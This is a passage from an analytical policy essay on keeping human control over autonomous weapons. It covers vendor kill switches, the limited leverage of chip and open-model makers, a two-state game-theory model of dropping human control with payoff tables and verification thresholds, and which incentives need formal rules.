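A vendor that can switch off its product remotely can enforce a limit on its use without going to court. An army has good reasons to forbid remote shutdown, because an accidental one in battle could kill its soldiers, and an enemy who broke into the vendor's network could cause one on purpose. But a vendor without a switch has to rely on its contract, and it may never find out that the army has broken the terms. Armed forces need their own off switch to supervise an autonomous weapon, so a ban on remote shutdown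 by the vendor should not remove the operator's switch.

### Makers of chips and general-purpose models

Some developers have no contract with the armed force that uses their product. Nvidia did not sell Russia the Jetson Orin computers in the drones found in Zaporizhzhia, and US export controls forbid such sales. But the computers are small and cheap and have many civilian uses, so resellers can pass them on. Nvidia can investigate its distributors, but it has no practical way to ensure that a person approves the drones' actions.

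Companies that publish their models for anyone to download have even less control. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence tasks. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but a licence has little effect on users the company can't identify or sue.

The same is true of the image-recognition software that small drones are most likely to use. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Other researchers released a better version within months.

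Chip and model makers can do more to preserve human control when the customer needs something from them after the sale, such as updates, technical support or access to a model that runs only on the company's servers. A drone maker with a downloaded recognition program needs none of these, and such a program is better suited to guiding a weapon than a large language model in a data centre is.

### A two-state game

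States face a problem similar to that of suppliers. Each state may prefer that all states keep human control but fear being the only one that does. A simple game shows when that fear determines what they do.

Two equal states each choose whether to keep human control of their weapons or drop it. If both keep it, each scores 0. If only one drops it, that state gains 4 points for its military advantage and its rival loses 4. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, and each loses 1 point for the risk that their machines start a war. Any state that drops human control also loses 1 point for accidents, such as attacks on its own troops. The first number in each cell is State A's score.

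| | B keeps human control | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **A drops it** | 3, −4 | −2, −2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping human control whether B keeps it (3 rather than 0) or drops it (−2 rather than −4). B reasons in the same way, so both drop human control and score −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would each have scored by keeping it.

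More generally, let the military advantage be *m*, the accident cost *a* and the escalation cost *s*. Dropping human control pays whatever the rival does if *a* + *s* < *m*. Keeping it pays whatever the rival does if *a* > *m*. Between these two conditions, each state wants to do the opposite of its rival. With *m* = 4:

| Accident cost | Escalation cost | Score for dropping alone | Score if both drop | Best choice |
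|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Drop, whatever the rival does |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −5 | Drop only if the rival keeps human control |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −6 | Keep, whatever the rival does |

The middle row is perhaps the most worrying. A greater danger of accidental war makes the outcome worse if both states drop human control, but each still gains if it alone does so. Each may therefore try to move first and make its decision hard to reverse, hoping the other will not follow. Harm from accidents is a better deterrent because a state suffers it even when its rival keeps human control.

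Verification can also deter states from dropping human control. Suppose the original costs apply and each state keeps human control unless it catches the other dropping it, in which case it drops it too. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is *p*, a state that cheats expects 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 3 − 5*p*. A state therefore expects to lose by cheating when *p* is above 60 per cent. If the accident cost rises from 1 to 2, the threshold falls to 40 per cent, so the two remedies reinforce each other.

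Even good verification does not guarantee restraint. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is 80 per cent (*p* = 0.8), a state that cheats against a restrained rival expects −1, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that both are following. But a state that starts with restraint against a rival that has already dropped human control expects −2.4, slightly worse than the −2 it would get by dropping it at once. Mutual restraint and mutual abandonment of human control are therefore both stable, and each government needs reason to believe that the other will start with restraint. No current method of checking autonomous weapons looks close to that 80 per cent detection rate.

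The size of the military advantage is also uncertain. With the original costs, dropping human control is not always the best choice if the advantage is below 2, and is never the best choice if the advantage is below 1. Terminal guidance gave Ukraine much of the benefit of autonomy while operators still chose the targets, so the extra advantage from full autonomy may be small for some weapons. It is probably larger for defence against massed attacks and for long-range strikes where no link to an operator can survive. Governments that overestimate the advantage may drop human control even when doing so makes them worse off.

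### Which incentives need a rule

Even if no law required it, militaries would keep some human operators because commanders want to be able to recall a weapon and fear hitting friendly troops, and because recognition software is unreliable. These incentives protect the force that uses the weapon more than the civilians near the target, and the one that comes from unreliable software will weaken as the software improves. Employees can also refuse to work on a contract without any law, though a competitor may take it instead.

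The Pentagon created the advantage of a shorter approval procedure and can remove it. Lawsuits depend on what courts and legislators allow, and in the United States they currently allow few. Verification between rivals requires an agreement about what to verify. A company's own contract limit depends partly on rules. No rule required Anthropic to write its limit, but whether a company can keep such a limit depends on how far the law lets the government punish it for refusing.

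Public opinion and foreign buyers seem to have the most effect when they lead to a rule, such as a procurement standard that every supplier must meet. Such a standard also keeps careful suppliers from losing orders to less careful ones. The case for a rule is strongest for long-range weapons with good recognition software, because commanders lose little by giving up control of them, and the people most at risk from the weapons' mistakes have no say in buying them.
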